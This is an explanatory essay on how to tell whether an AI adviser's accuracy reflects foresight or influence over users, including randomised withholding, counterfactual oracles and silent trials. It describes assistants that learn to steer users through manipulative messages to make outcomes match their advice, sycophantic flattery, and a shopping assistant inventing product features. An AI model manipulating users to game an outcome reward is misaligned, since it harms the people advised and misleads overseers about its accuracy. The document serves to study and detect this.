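# How to tell whether an adviser's accuracy comes from foresight or from influence over users

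## Why a correct prediction can mislead

An adviser's record of correct predictions is weaker evidence of good judgment when the people who receive the advice also decide the outcome, because the advice may have helped produce that outcome. Economists and sociologists have written about this problem since the 1920s. It has become a practical concern for AI assistants because developers can now train them with rewards that depend on what happens after the conversation ends.

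Suppose university students ask an AI assistant whether to stay on a course or drop it. The assistant recommends one or the other and gives reasons. After the deadline for dropping, the developer checks the enrolment list and credits the assistant for every student who followed its recommendation. This is an outcome-matching reward, which the assistant receives when the outcome agrees with its advice. The match rate is the share of students whose choice agrees with the advice.

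Suppose the match rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent over a few months of training. The assistant may have become better at judging students, having learned, for example, that someone who has missed three assignments and works night shifts will probably drop the course whatever anyone tells them. Or it may have become more persuasive, so that undecided students now leave the conversation determined to follow its recommendation. Both explanations fit the enrolment list equally well.

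The first explanation is foresight, meaning the accuracy beyond chance agreement that would remain if nobody received the advice. If nine students in ten stay on their courses anyway, an assistant that always answers "stay" will be right nine times in ten without knowing anything about any of them. The second explanation is influence, which covers any effect of the advice on the outcome. Influence can be welcome, as when a student about to drop statistics learns that the degree requires it and gladly stays. Steering is a narrower and more worrying kind of influence that serves to make outcomes match the advice rather than to benefit the student.

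### From approval to outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives ChatGPT a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. What the model learns depends on where the ratings come from, and for much of the history of AI assistants they came mainly from people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method, in which developers train a second model to imitate human preferences between responses and then use its scores as the reward.

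People give these ratings during or just after a conversation, before they know how the advice turned out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI concluded can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The data are observational, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern may partly reflect a real wish to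 defer.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that people can approve of advice that does not benefit them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on the immediate ratings of simulated customers. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the customers' purchases fell, and one assistant told a customer that two products had a screen resolution that neither had. The researchers got better results by showing evaluators a simulated aftermath before asking for a rating.

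This is why scoring advice on its consequences is appealing, though it is harder than collecting clicks. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for well-being, points out that the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training falls back on quick substitutes such as engagement. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning long-run measures of users, including loss of skill, into rewards or constraints. By comparison, rewarding advice that matches the outcome looks appealingly easy, because it requires only the advice and the enrolment list, with no rater or theory of well-being.

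Forecasting research has shown that models can learn from delayed outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about news events, showing it only material from before each event and rewarding it according to the probability it had given to the actual outcome. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses live questions. Each evening it collects forecasts on questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and it rewards the models when the answers come in. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

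These gains are good evidence of foresight because the forecasts could not affect the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used events that had already happened when training began. Han and colleagues' system works in real time, but it stores its forecasts for training instead of delivering them to the people they concern, and delivering a forecast would not change the weather in Dallas anyway. The stay-or-drop assistant earns the same kind of reward, but it talks to the person whose decision determines whether its prediction is correct.

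### What the reward leaves out

The training program receives a conversation and a score for each student, and the score depends only on whether the recommendation matches the enrolment list. Suppose the assistant sends similar students two versions of a "drop" recommendation, one that calmly reviews the workload and another that dwells on the humiliation of failing. If more students drop after reading the second version, it scores higher on average, and training makes messages like it more common. Neither the developer nor the assistant has to intend this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour increases its reward in training, and gives the example of recommender systems that could gain by making their users more predictable.

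The reward can also distort which recommendation the assistant gives. Dropping a course may take one click, whereas staying takes weeks of work with many chances to give up. A student who could go either way is therefore more likely to follow through on a recommendation to drop, so the assistant earns more reward by giving it, regardless of which choice would be better for the student. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describe the same problem for a widely trusted system that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either prediction would be accurate, and rewarding accuracy does not favor the one that is better for people. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, learns only from predictions that stayed hidden until the event.

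An assistant with such a reward won't necessarily learn to steer students. If students hardly ever change their minds, the assistant can raise its reward only through better judgment. It also has to happen to produce persuasive messages during training before they can be reinforced. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats the incentive as dependent on how much power a system has over the people it deals with. That power has to be measured case by case.

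### Self-fulfilling prophecies and performative prediction

Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gave the problem its best-known name. It defines such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. Its main example is a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. In another, close to the course example, a student convinced of failure worries instead of studying and then does badly in the examination. Merton also noted that the outcome becomes misleading evidence, since the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. Predictions about Halley's comet cannot mislead in this way, because they do not alter its orbit.

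Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. "Self-fulfilling prediction" is now used more loosely for any prediction that helps bring about what it predicts, even one that had a fair chance of coming true anyway. A prediction can also change behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't occur, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a student might read "drop" and stay on out of defiance, which would lower the assistant's match rate.

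Economists have long debated whether a forecast can be accurate when it affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing the forecast. Suppose 30 per cent of students would stay if the assistant announced that nobody would, 90 per cent would stay if it announced that everybody would, and the figure rises evenly in between. An announcement of 75 per cent would then come exactly true, even if only half the students would have stayed without an announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private when it cannot affect events and public when it can. Sealed advice, which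 someone records but shows to nobody who could affect the outcome, is private in this sense.

Machine learning researchers took up the subject much later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proposed judging a model on the data that arise after people start using it, whereas earlier theory had assumed that the model's predictions don't affect the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner pointed out that a model can therefore predict well either by learning the existing pattern or by steering the population towards one on which it makes smaller errors.

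Stricter tests of the same records may not reveal that an adviser's accuracy came from influence. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of calibration. These tests require that events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen about 70 per cent of the time, both overall and within many subgroups. Someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good. Perdomo also showed that such predictions can be useless. Suppose an assistant told every student that they had a 50 per cent chance of staying enrolled, and this unsettled them so much that half dropped out at random. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish one student from another.

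*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on performative prediction, now a sizeable technical field. Most of the field's methods aim to find models that perform well on the data that results from their own use, and the survey sorts these methods by how much the model's owner knows about how people will react. In one of the survey's guiding examples, American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. When the help works, the pupils graduate, so the prediction turns out wrong because the programme has succeeded. This is a case of outcome performativity, the research term for a prediction's causal effect on the outcome it concerns, and it shows that a fall in accuracy can be a good sign.

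For the student assistant, though, the comparison that matters most is between deploying it and not deploying it, and the field's central framework omits this. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework, by Perdomo and colleagues, only compares deployed models with one another. The framework therefore doesn't define the effect of deployment itself.

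### With and without the advice

Statisticians describe the missing case using potential outcomes. One is what a student would do after reading the advice, and the other is what the same student would do if the advice stayed sealed. When the assistant recommends "stay", four combinations of these outcomes are possible.

| If the advice stays sealed | If the student reads "stay" | Match? | Effect of the advice |
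|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Yes | None |
| Drops | Stays | Yes | Towards the advice |
| Drops | Drops | No | None |
| Stays | Drops | No | Against the advice |

The records are identical for the first two rows. In both, the assistant recommended staying and the student stayed. The rows differ only in the first column, which nobody can observe once the student has read the advice, because the student cannot go back and face the deadline again without having asked.

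Students who never consulted the assistant are an unreliable comparison group, because students who ask for advice are more likely to be wavering, which probably makes them harder to predict and easier to influence. Merton's own evidence has a similar weakness. White trade unionists of the time justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers, and Merton argued that the exclusion itself had driven them to strikebreaking. As evidence, he noted that strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. This comparison supports his argument, but those industries may have differed from the rest in other ways.

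Random assignment removes that doubt. The assistant writes a recommendation for every student who asks, and a coin toss decides whether the student sees it. Those who don't see it are the withheld group. Because the toss doesn't depend on motivation, grades or anything else about the students, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, and more reliably so as the groups get larger. The withheld group's behavior is therefore a fair estimate of what the other students would have done without the advice.

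Suppose 1,000 students ask for advice, guessing would match half of their choices, and the assistant's predictions match 80 per cent of choices among students who read their advice. If the match rate is 78 per cent among those whose advice was withheld, almost all of the assistant's accuracy above chance comes from foresight. If it is 55 per cent, foresight accounts for 5 points above chance and influence for the other 25. Comparing the groups does not show how much of that influence is steering, because a student who stays after learning of a degree requirement counts the same as one who stays because the assistant exaggerated the drawbacks of leaving. Telling these cases apart requires further evidence, such as later grades or whether the students regretted their choice.

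## What a test has to measure

To separate foresight from influence, a tester needs three match rates. H1 is the match rate among students who see their advice. H0 is the match rate in the withheld group, whose advice stays sealed. B is the match rate that luck alone would produce. To find B, the tester shuffles the sealed recommendations among the students of the withheld group and counts how often they agree with what those students did. The average over many shuffles follows a short formula. If the assistant recommends staying to a share r of the group, and a share s of the group stays, then

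B = rs + (1 − r)(1 − s).

Foresight is H0 − B, and influence on the match rate is H1 − H0.

When nine students in ten stay on their courses, an assistant that always answers "stay" has an H0 and a B of 0.90, so it has no foresight. An assistant that answers "drop" for exactly the one in ten who drop has an H0 of 1 and a B of 0.82, so it has 18 points of foresight. The advice is shuffled on paper after the deadline. Sending students advice written for someone else would be a different experiment. B also has to be calculated from the withheld group, because advice that persuades people to stay changes s.

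In the example of 1,000 students, H1 is 0.80, H0 is 0.55 and B is 0.50, which gives the 5 points of foresight and 25 of influence. B is 0.50 whenever the assistant recommends staying to half of the students, regardless of how many students stay. Influence does not require foresight. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports an experiment in which people who learned of badly wrong algorithmic scores about themselves shifted their behaviour towards those scores.

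Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error in a similar way. Its error after deployment equals its error on the population before deployment, plus the change in error that deployment causes. For the student assistant, that is 0.20 = 0.45 + (0.20 − 0.45). They call the first part "learning" and the second "steering", so their "steering" covers all influence, including welcome influence.

### How many matches the advice caused

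The advice may have changed the choices of many more than 25 students in every 100, because H1 − H0 is a net figure. Some students may match only because they read the advice, while others would have matched without it but reject it once they see it. The table shows two ways in which 1,000 students could produce the same match rates.

| How the student responds | If nobody defies the advice | If as many as possible defy it |
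|---|---|---|
| Matches with or without seeing the advice | 550 | 350 |
| Matches only after seeing it | 250 | 450 |
| Matches only if it stays sealed | 0 | 200 |
| Never matches | 200 | 0 |

In both columns, 800 students match when they see the advice and 550 when they don't. No experiment of this kind can distinguish the columns, because no student can be observed both with and without the advice.

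Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what such data can establish about the "probability of necessity", the chance that an event would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the share of matches among advised students that would not have happened if the advice had stayed sealed. With random assignment, this share is at least (H1 − H0)/H1 and at most (1 − H0)/H1, capped at 100 per cent. In the example, the limits are 31 per cent (0.25/0.80) and 56 per cent (0.45/0.80). Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these limits without further data or assumptions.

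The lower limit is the exact answer if the advice never causes anyone to do the opposite. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Here it means that no student who would have stayed anyway drops after reading "stay", and no student who would have dropped anyway stays after reading "drop". The assumption is plausible for a bland reminder but less so for an argued recommendation, because a student who finds the arguments weak may become more confident in the opposite choice.

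Courts face a similar problem when deciding whether a product caused a particular person's illness, and they have often required that exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl showed that, without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half. By that standard, the experiment could prove that the advice caused most of the matches only if H1 were more than twice H0. This is impossible when H0 is 0.55, because H1 cannot exceed 1.

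More data can narrow the range. In an invented lawsuit from the same paper, 16 of every 1,000 patients die when a trial assigns them a drug, and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. Those figures alone suggest that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among people taking it. But when patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The non-users' deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 across all 2,000 people, which is the total death rate the trial predicts if nobody takes the drug. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and it caused both users' deaths. A university could combine random withholding with records from a term in which students chose whether to open their recommendation, provided that the students and the advice were comparable.

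Facts about the students help too, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*. Suppose half the students are first-years, and advice raises their match rate from 0.35 to 0.95 but lowers the older students' rate from 0.75 to 0.65. The overall rates are still 0.55 without advice and 0.80 with it. But the advice must have caused at least 300 matches per 1,000 students, all among first-years, which raises the lower limit to 37.5 per cent. The fall in the older students' rate also proves that some of them defied the advice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another to tighten the limits.

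### Forecasts and conditional claims

"You will stay" is a forecast of behaviour, and the enrolment list shows whether it was right. "Staying will turn out well" is a claim about what happens if the student stays, usually with an implied comparison to dropping the course. An assistant can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a student may stay, as forecast, and then fail a course that a better adviser would have told them to drop.

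Sealing a forecast tests it fairly, but cannot show how staying compares with dropping. Each student in the withheld group either stays or drops, so the tester never sees how the other choice would have turned out. Comparing the grades of those who stayed with the grades of those who dropped would be misleading, because the students who stayed were probably better prepared. The tester needs results under both actions from comparable students, such as the winners and losers of a lottery for places on an oversubscribed course.

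*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes what can happen when people mistake a prediction that depends on what they do for one that holds regardless. A model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct for patients who received the usual care, which for asthmatics meant going straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent asthmatics home because of the rating would have put them in danger. The paper also points out that "high risk" can mean high risk whatever anyone does or high risk unless someone intervenes. Likewise, "You will probably fail this course" could be a reason to leave or to find a tutor.

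Asking the assistant for conditional claims and rewarding the ones that come true still leaves it an incentive to mislead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a numerical example that fits the student case. Suppose staying gives a student a 50 per cent chance of graduating on time and dropping gives a 25 per cent chance. The student takes whichever option the assistant rates higher, and the developer scores the assistant by squared error on that option.

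If the assistant reports both chances truthfully, the student stays. The result is then a coin toss, with an expected error of 0.25. If the assistant instead reports a 20 per cent chance for staying and 25 per cent for dropping, the student drops. The figure for dropping is correct, and its expected error is only about 0.19. The assistant scores better by sending the student to the worse option, and nobody discovers that the figure for staying was false, because nobody stays. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. They proved that no ordinary scoring rule avoids the problem in general. One remedy they discuss is to score the forecaster on how well the user fares after acting on the forecast, which requires a measure of the user's benefit.

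*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that predictions affect outcomes through the actions people take in response, so making a claim conditional on the action removes the effect. This works only if the prediction doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. A student told that staying has a 20 per cent chance of success might stay anyway, but lose heart and study less. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge this possibility but expect the effect to be small when the person deciding does not also carry out the treatment, and when patients either aren't told the prediction or are told it sensitively. The first condition fails when an assistant talks directly to a student, because the student both makes the decision and does the coursework. A careful test of "staying will pay off" would therefore also check whether hearing the claim changes how well the students who stay perform.

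### Influence and benefit

Good advice is supposed to change what people do. Perdomo calls predictions' power to shape outcomes "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease and poverty in order to reduce them. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes a tension between forecasting people's outcomes reliably and steering them to better ones. For example, the school districts' warnings turn out wrong when the extra help works. On this view, the 25 points of influence may be the best thing about the student assistant, and a test that penalised them would favour advisers whom users ignore.

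The objection is a sound defence of influence, but the match rate counts helpful and harmful changes of mind alike. Because a coin toss assigned students to the withheld group, the developer can also measure benefit separately. Suppose the standard is completing the year's credits, and 60 per cent of the withheld group do so. If 68 per cent of the advised students complete them, the advice helped on average, and if only 52 per cent do, it did harm on average. H1, H0 and B could be the same in both cases.

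The developer should fix the standard before seeing any results, because someone who chooses afterwards among grades, credits, stress and satisfaction can usually find one that improved. The standard should also be hard for the advice to distort. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a teacher who expects a student to do well and therefore marks an ordinary essay generously, so the prediction comes true without any change in the student's work. Similarly, students who took the assistant's advice to drop may later call it a good decision partly because the assistant told them it would be. Exams marked by someone who hasn't seen the advice are safer evidence, although they leave out much of what students care about.

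Measuring benefit still does not identify steering with certainty. Sincere advice can turn out badly, and an assistant that pushes people towards easily fulfilled recommendations will sometimes help them by accident. The evidence for steering is stronger when the assistant's influence grows or is strongest where it raises the match rate, the measure it is rewarded for. This happens when training raises H1 − H0 month after month while students' results stay flat or get worse, or when the assistant presses hardest for whichever choice students find easiest to carry out, regardless of their grades or plans.

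High influence can come with benefit even when the adviser has no foresight. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968, at a school they called Oak School. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains, but they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'.

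High influence can also do harm. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider a defendant whom a risk-assessment tool rates as likely to reoffend. The defendant goes to prison, and prison becomes the main cause of further crime. The tool has classified the defendant correctly for the wrong reason, and someone who checked only whether high-risk defendants reoffended would not see a problem.

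Advice that has little influence on the predicted outcome can still help or harm the people who hear it. A rain forecast does not change the weather, but it benefits anyone who takes an umbrella. Van Basshuysen (2023) gives a hypothetical example of harm in *Austinian model evaluation*. Modellers advise a government to pay people to get vaccinated and predict that enough of them will do so. The prediction comes true, but the payments have only replaced concern for others as people's motive, and just as many would have been vaccinated without them. The government has wasted the money, and people may be less willing to volunteer next time. Similarly, a student who would have stayed anyway might spend the term anxious because of what the assistant said. H1 and H0 would be equal, and only the separate measure of benefit could reveal the harm.

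### What "accurate" means when predictions act on the world

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a prediction that made itself true should count as accurate. On one view it does, if the outcome matches the prediction after people have heard it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) builds on this view by treating a prediction as honest when it is a fixed point, meaning that it comes exactly true once announced, like the forecast that 75 per cent of students would stay. This standard corresponds to H1, which also compares outcomes with advice that people have seen.

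A fixed point need not be unique. If depositors believe whatever a forecaster announces about a bank, either "it will fail" or "it will survive" may come true, and the standard gives no reason to prefer survival. Zezulka and Genin raise a further objection. In their example, gamblers bet on which pneumonia patients will die, and doctors start using the bets to decide whom to admit. If the gamblers rate asthmatics as low risk, the doctors send them home and many die, but if the gamblers rate them as high risk, they get intensive care and survive. The only bet that comes true is a middling risk that produces middling care, which leaves asthmatics worse off than they could have been.

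Perdomo gives an example in which the most extreme forecasts are the most accurate. The chance of an event stays within one percentage point of whatever the forecaster announces, always slightly nearer to an even chance. Announcing 50 per cent gives an expected squared error of about 0.25, whereas announcing 0 or 100 per cent gives 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to actively shape outcomes. This is worrying if the event is a student leaving university, because the forecaster scores equally well by making it nearly certain or nearly impossible.

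A rival answer is to judge such predictions by whether they achieve their purpose. Van Basshuysen takes the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying "I promise" is an action that can succeed or fail rather than a description that can be true or false. Likewise, a model built to change the world succeeds if it brings about the intended change, and a true prediction is not enough to show that it did. Traders adopted the Black–Scholes–Merton model to price options, and market prices came to resemble the model's predictions, but the model might simply have predicted well. Prices had differed widely from the model's before it was published, and the gap shrank quickly afterwards, which is evidence that the model influenced them.

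This approach requires someone to choose the purpose. According to *Performative Paternalism* (2025), critics hold that changing the world "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", because scientists would be imposing their own values while appearing only to follow the evidence. Zezulka and Genin add that using a model this way may not work for long. They imagine modellers who skew the risk scores of unemployed women so that more get job training. Caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, stop trusting them and change how they allocate places, which leaves the women worse off. Students would probably also discount an assistant's estimates if they discovered that it skewed them for the students' own good.

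Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen under each available choice, holding those predictions to ordinary standards of accuracy, and leaving the decision to the people concerned. An adviser would tell the student the likely results of staying and of dropping without guessing which the student will do. This respects the student's goals and suits advice best of the three answers. It is also the hardest to check, since it requires evidence about choices that people did not make, and it assumes that hearing the estimates does not change them.

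Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem on any of these views because they hide mistakes. Mertens, King and colleagues make this point about medical prognosis. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, the death appears to confirm their judgment even when the patient could have recovered. They never learn of the error, so they repeat it with later patients. One way to avoid this is to seal the predictions, since a doctor who never sees a prediction cannot act on it.

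## Withholding advice at random

Sealing a random share of the student assistant's recommendations lets the university measure both foresight and influence in the same term, among comparable students. Sealing all of them would show how well the assistant predicts but not what its advice does, because no student would receive any.

### Running the trial

The assistant writes a recommendation for every student who asks, and the university stores each one before a computer randomly chooses which students see theirs. If the choice came first and the assistant could detect the result, it might write differently for students who would see their recommendations than for those who wouldn't. The withheld recommendations would then no longer represent the ones that students read.

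A conversational assistant's advice is harder to seal than a printed score, because a question such as "How would you feel if you failed?" can sway a student before any recommendation appears. If the university seals only the final recommendation, students in both groups still hear the question, and its effect looks like foresight in the results. The cleanest solution is to generate the advice from the student's first message and academic record and seal all of it, but this limits the test to advice the assistant can give in a single reply.

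The university also has to decide what students see when the assistant's advice is withheld. If they see a blank page, the assistant's measured influence includes the effect of telling students that their degree requires statistics. Showing them a neutral page that lists deadlines and degree requirements removes that effect, so the measurement includes only what the recommendation and its arguments add.

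After the deadline, the university looks up every student's choice in the registrar's list. It shouldn't ask advised students in a follow-up chat instead, because some may say they followed the recommendation when they didn't. The analyst keeps each student in the group that the draw assigned, including those who never opened their recommendation, since students who ignore advice probably differ from those who read it. The analyst then compares the two groups' match rates and credits completed.

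### Rewarding only unread answers

Random sealing can also be part of training. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The design is meant to ensure that a system capable enough to talk its users into giving it more control would gain nothing by trying.

The system gives an answer *o* about some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, an "erasure" *E* happens, which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic process waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

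R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)².

Since only erased answers count, the system does best by minimising its average squared error in those cases, which has two parts:

average of (F − o)² given E = variance of F given E + (average of F given E − o)².

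Nobody reads an erased answer, so changing *o* cannot change *F*. The system therefore cannot change the variance, and it can improve its score only by moving *o* towards the average value of *F* when nobody has read the answer, which is the forecast without influence.

The probability of withholding advice doesn't affect which answer is best, but it does affect how quickly the system learns. An assistant that withheld 1 per cent of its advice and learned only from those cases would need about 512,000 conversations to collect as many cases as Turtel and colleagues' news forecaster learned from.

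Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When a prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would have been plus 0.6 times the prediction. A small neural network learned to predict the profits using only cases in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it.

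The company that makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a prediction makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6. The self-confirming prediction is 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if it is public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (exact) | 7.8 (prediction 1.8 too low) |
| 10.5 | 6 (prediction 4.5 too high) | 10.5 (exact) |

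The network's error fell to zero in erased cases but not in public ones. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the formula implies that the average squared error in public cases should settle at about 19. Someone who judged the network by its public record would think it was a poor forecaster, even though it had learned what it was supposed to learn.

The method removes the reward for influence but not the influence, since publishing a prediction of 6 still raises the profit by 1.8. It also works only for questions that someone can settle after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is informative only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure.

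Their paper also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. Because people always read its answer, the paper recommends asking it questions whose best answer stays the same once people hear it. The worst questions, in their view, are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. A wavering student's question about whether to stay or drop can have this problem, even though the list contains only two answers.

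*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version that erases answers only inside the system's model of the world. The system works out which answer would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, and then shows that answer to real people. No user has an answer withheld, but the system's records then lack cases in which people saw a blank screen, which random erasures in the real world would supply. Holtman also suggests learning from times when people asked about something else and got an answer that told them nothing about the present question. For the student assistant, that could mean studying students who asked only about housing, although those students may be less likely to drop a course in the first place.

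Armstrong has also proposed asking the same system for two forecasts, one assuming nobody reads its answer and one without that assumption. The gap between them indicates how manipulative the prediction could be. For the company in the table, the forecasts are 6 and 10.5, a gap of 4.5. For a particular student, the assistant might forecast a 50 per cent chance of staying if its advice stays sealed and an 85 per cent chance if the student reads "stay". The comparison gives a figure for each student, which no experiment can do. But the figure comes from the system under suspicion, so someone has to check both forecasts against real sealed and published cases. The gap also includes both welcome and unwelcome influence, and it depends on which prediction people see. Publishing 6, for example, moves the company's profit by only 1.8, not 4.5.

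### Silent trials and holdout sets

Hospitals already test new AI models in silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but the staff treating them cannot see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. On images set aside from the original data, the model scored 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and flagged every kidney as obstructed.

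The main cause was the format of the image files. After the team converted the new images to match the old ones, the score rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The study's outcome was whether the child eventually had surgery, which doctors partly decide, so showing them the predictions could have hidden the model's faults.

Other teams have used the same approach. *DEPLOYR* describes a system for running models inside medical records and reports silent trials of 12 models that make predictions about laboratory tests. The models' AUROC was generally several percentage points lower in these trials than on past records. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of sealed predictions for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital. Had staff seen the predictions,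 they could have made them come true, for instance by planning a discharge for the predicted day. These trials can measure foresight but not influence, because they have no group in which staff see the predictions. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam team's model that scores each day's outpatients without guiding their care, as groundwork for a later randomised evaluation.

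Once staff start using a score, the hospital no longer has clean data for updating it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, point out that the score then influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a score flags people with high blood pressure as likely to suffer a stroke or heart attack, and doctors treat them. Fewer of them fall ill, so a new score fitted to the latest records will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

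Repeated updating can lead to two bad results, according to Liley and colleagues. The scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect. In the example of the fictional companies, a forecaster that started at 6 and kept updating to the latest public profit would predict 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and approach 10.5. Alternatively, the scores may swing between two values. Doctors treat patients whom the score rates as high-risk, so the updated score rates similar patients as low-risk. Doctors then stop treating them, and the next update rates them as high-risk again.

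A holdout set prevents this. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving some randomly chosen patients ordinary care without a score, and fitting the next version of the model only to their records. Patients who got a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If the holdout set is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone, but each patient in the holdout set misses the benefit of the current score. Using published figures and simulated data, they estimated that for about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, a holdout set of 10,271 (2.6 per cent) would lead to the fewest cases of pre-eclampsia, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from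 8,103 to 12,438. Under common conditions, the best size for the holdout set rises only with the square root of the population, so the best share shrinks as the population grows. They also found that it is safer to make the holdout set somewhat too large than too small.

### Randomising each prompt

People consult some advisers many times, so researchers can randomise each piece of advice instead of each person. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes this design using HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. At five points in the day, such as lunchtime and the evening commute, the app had a 40 per cent chance of sending a suggestion to be active. Over 42 days this gave 210 randomisations per person. A wristband counted steps whether or not the app sent anything, so the researchers could compare each person's steps with and without a suggestion.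 The design therefore needs far fewer participants than an experiment that assigns each person to one group throughout.

Among the trial's 44 participants, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by an average of 14 per cent, from 253 to 288, though the evidence for that average was borderline. The increase was 66 per cent at the start and faded over the six weeks. An adviser's influence can therefore change as people get used to its advice, and a measurement from the first week may be badly out of date by the sixth.

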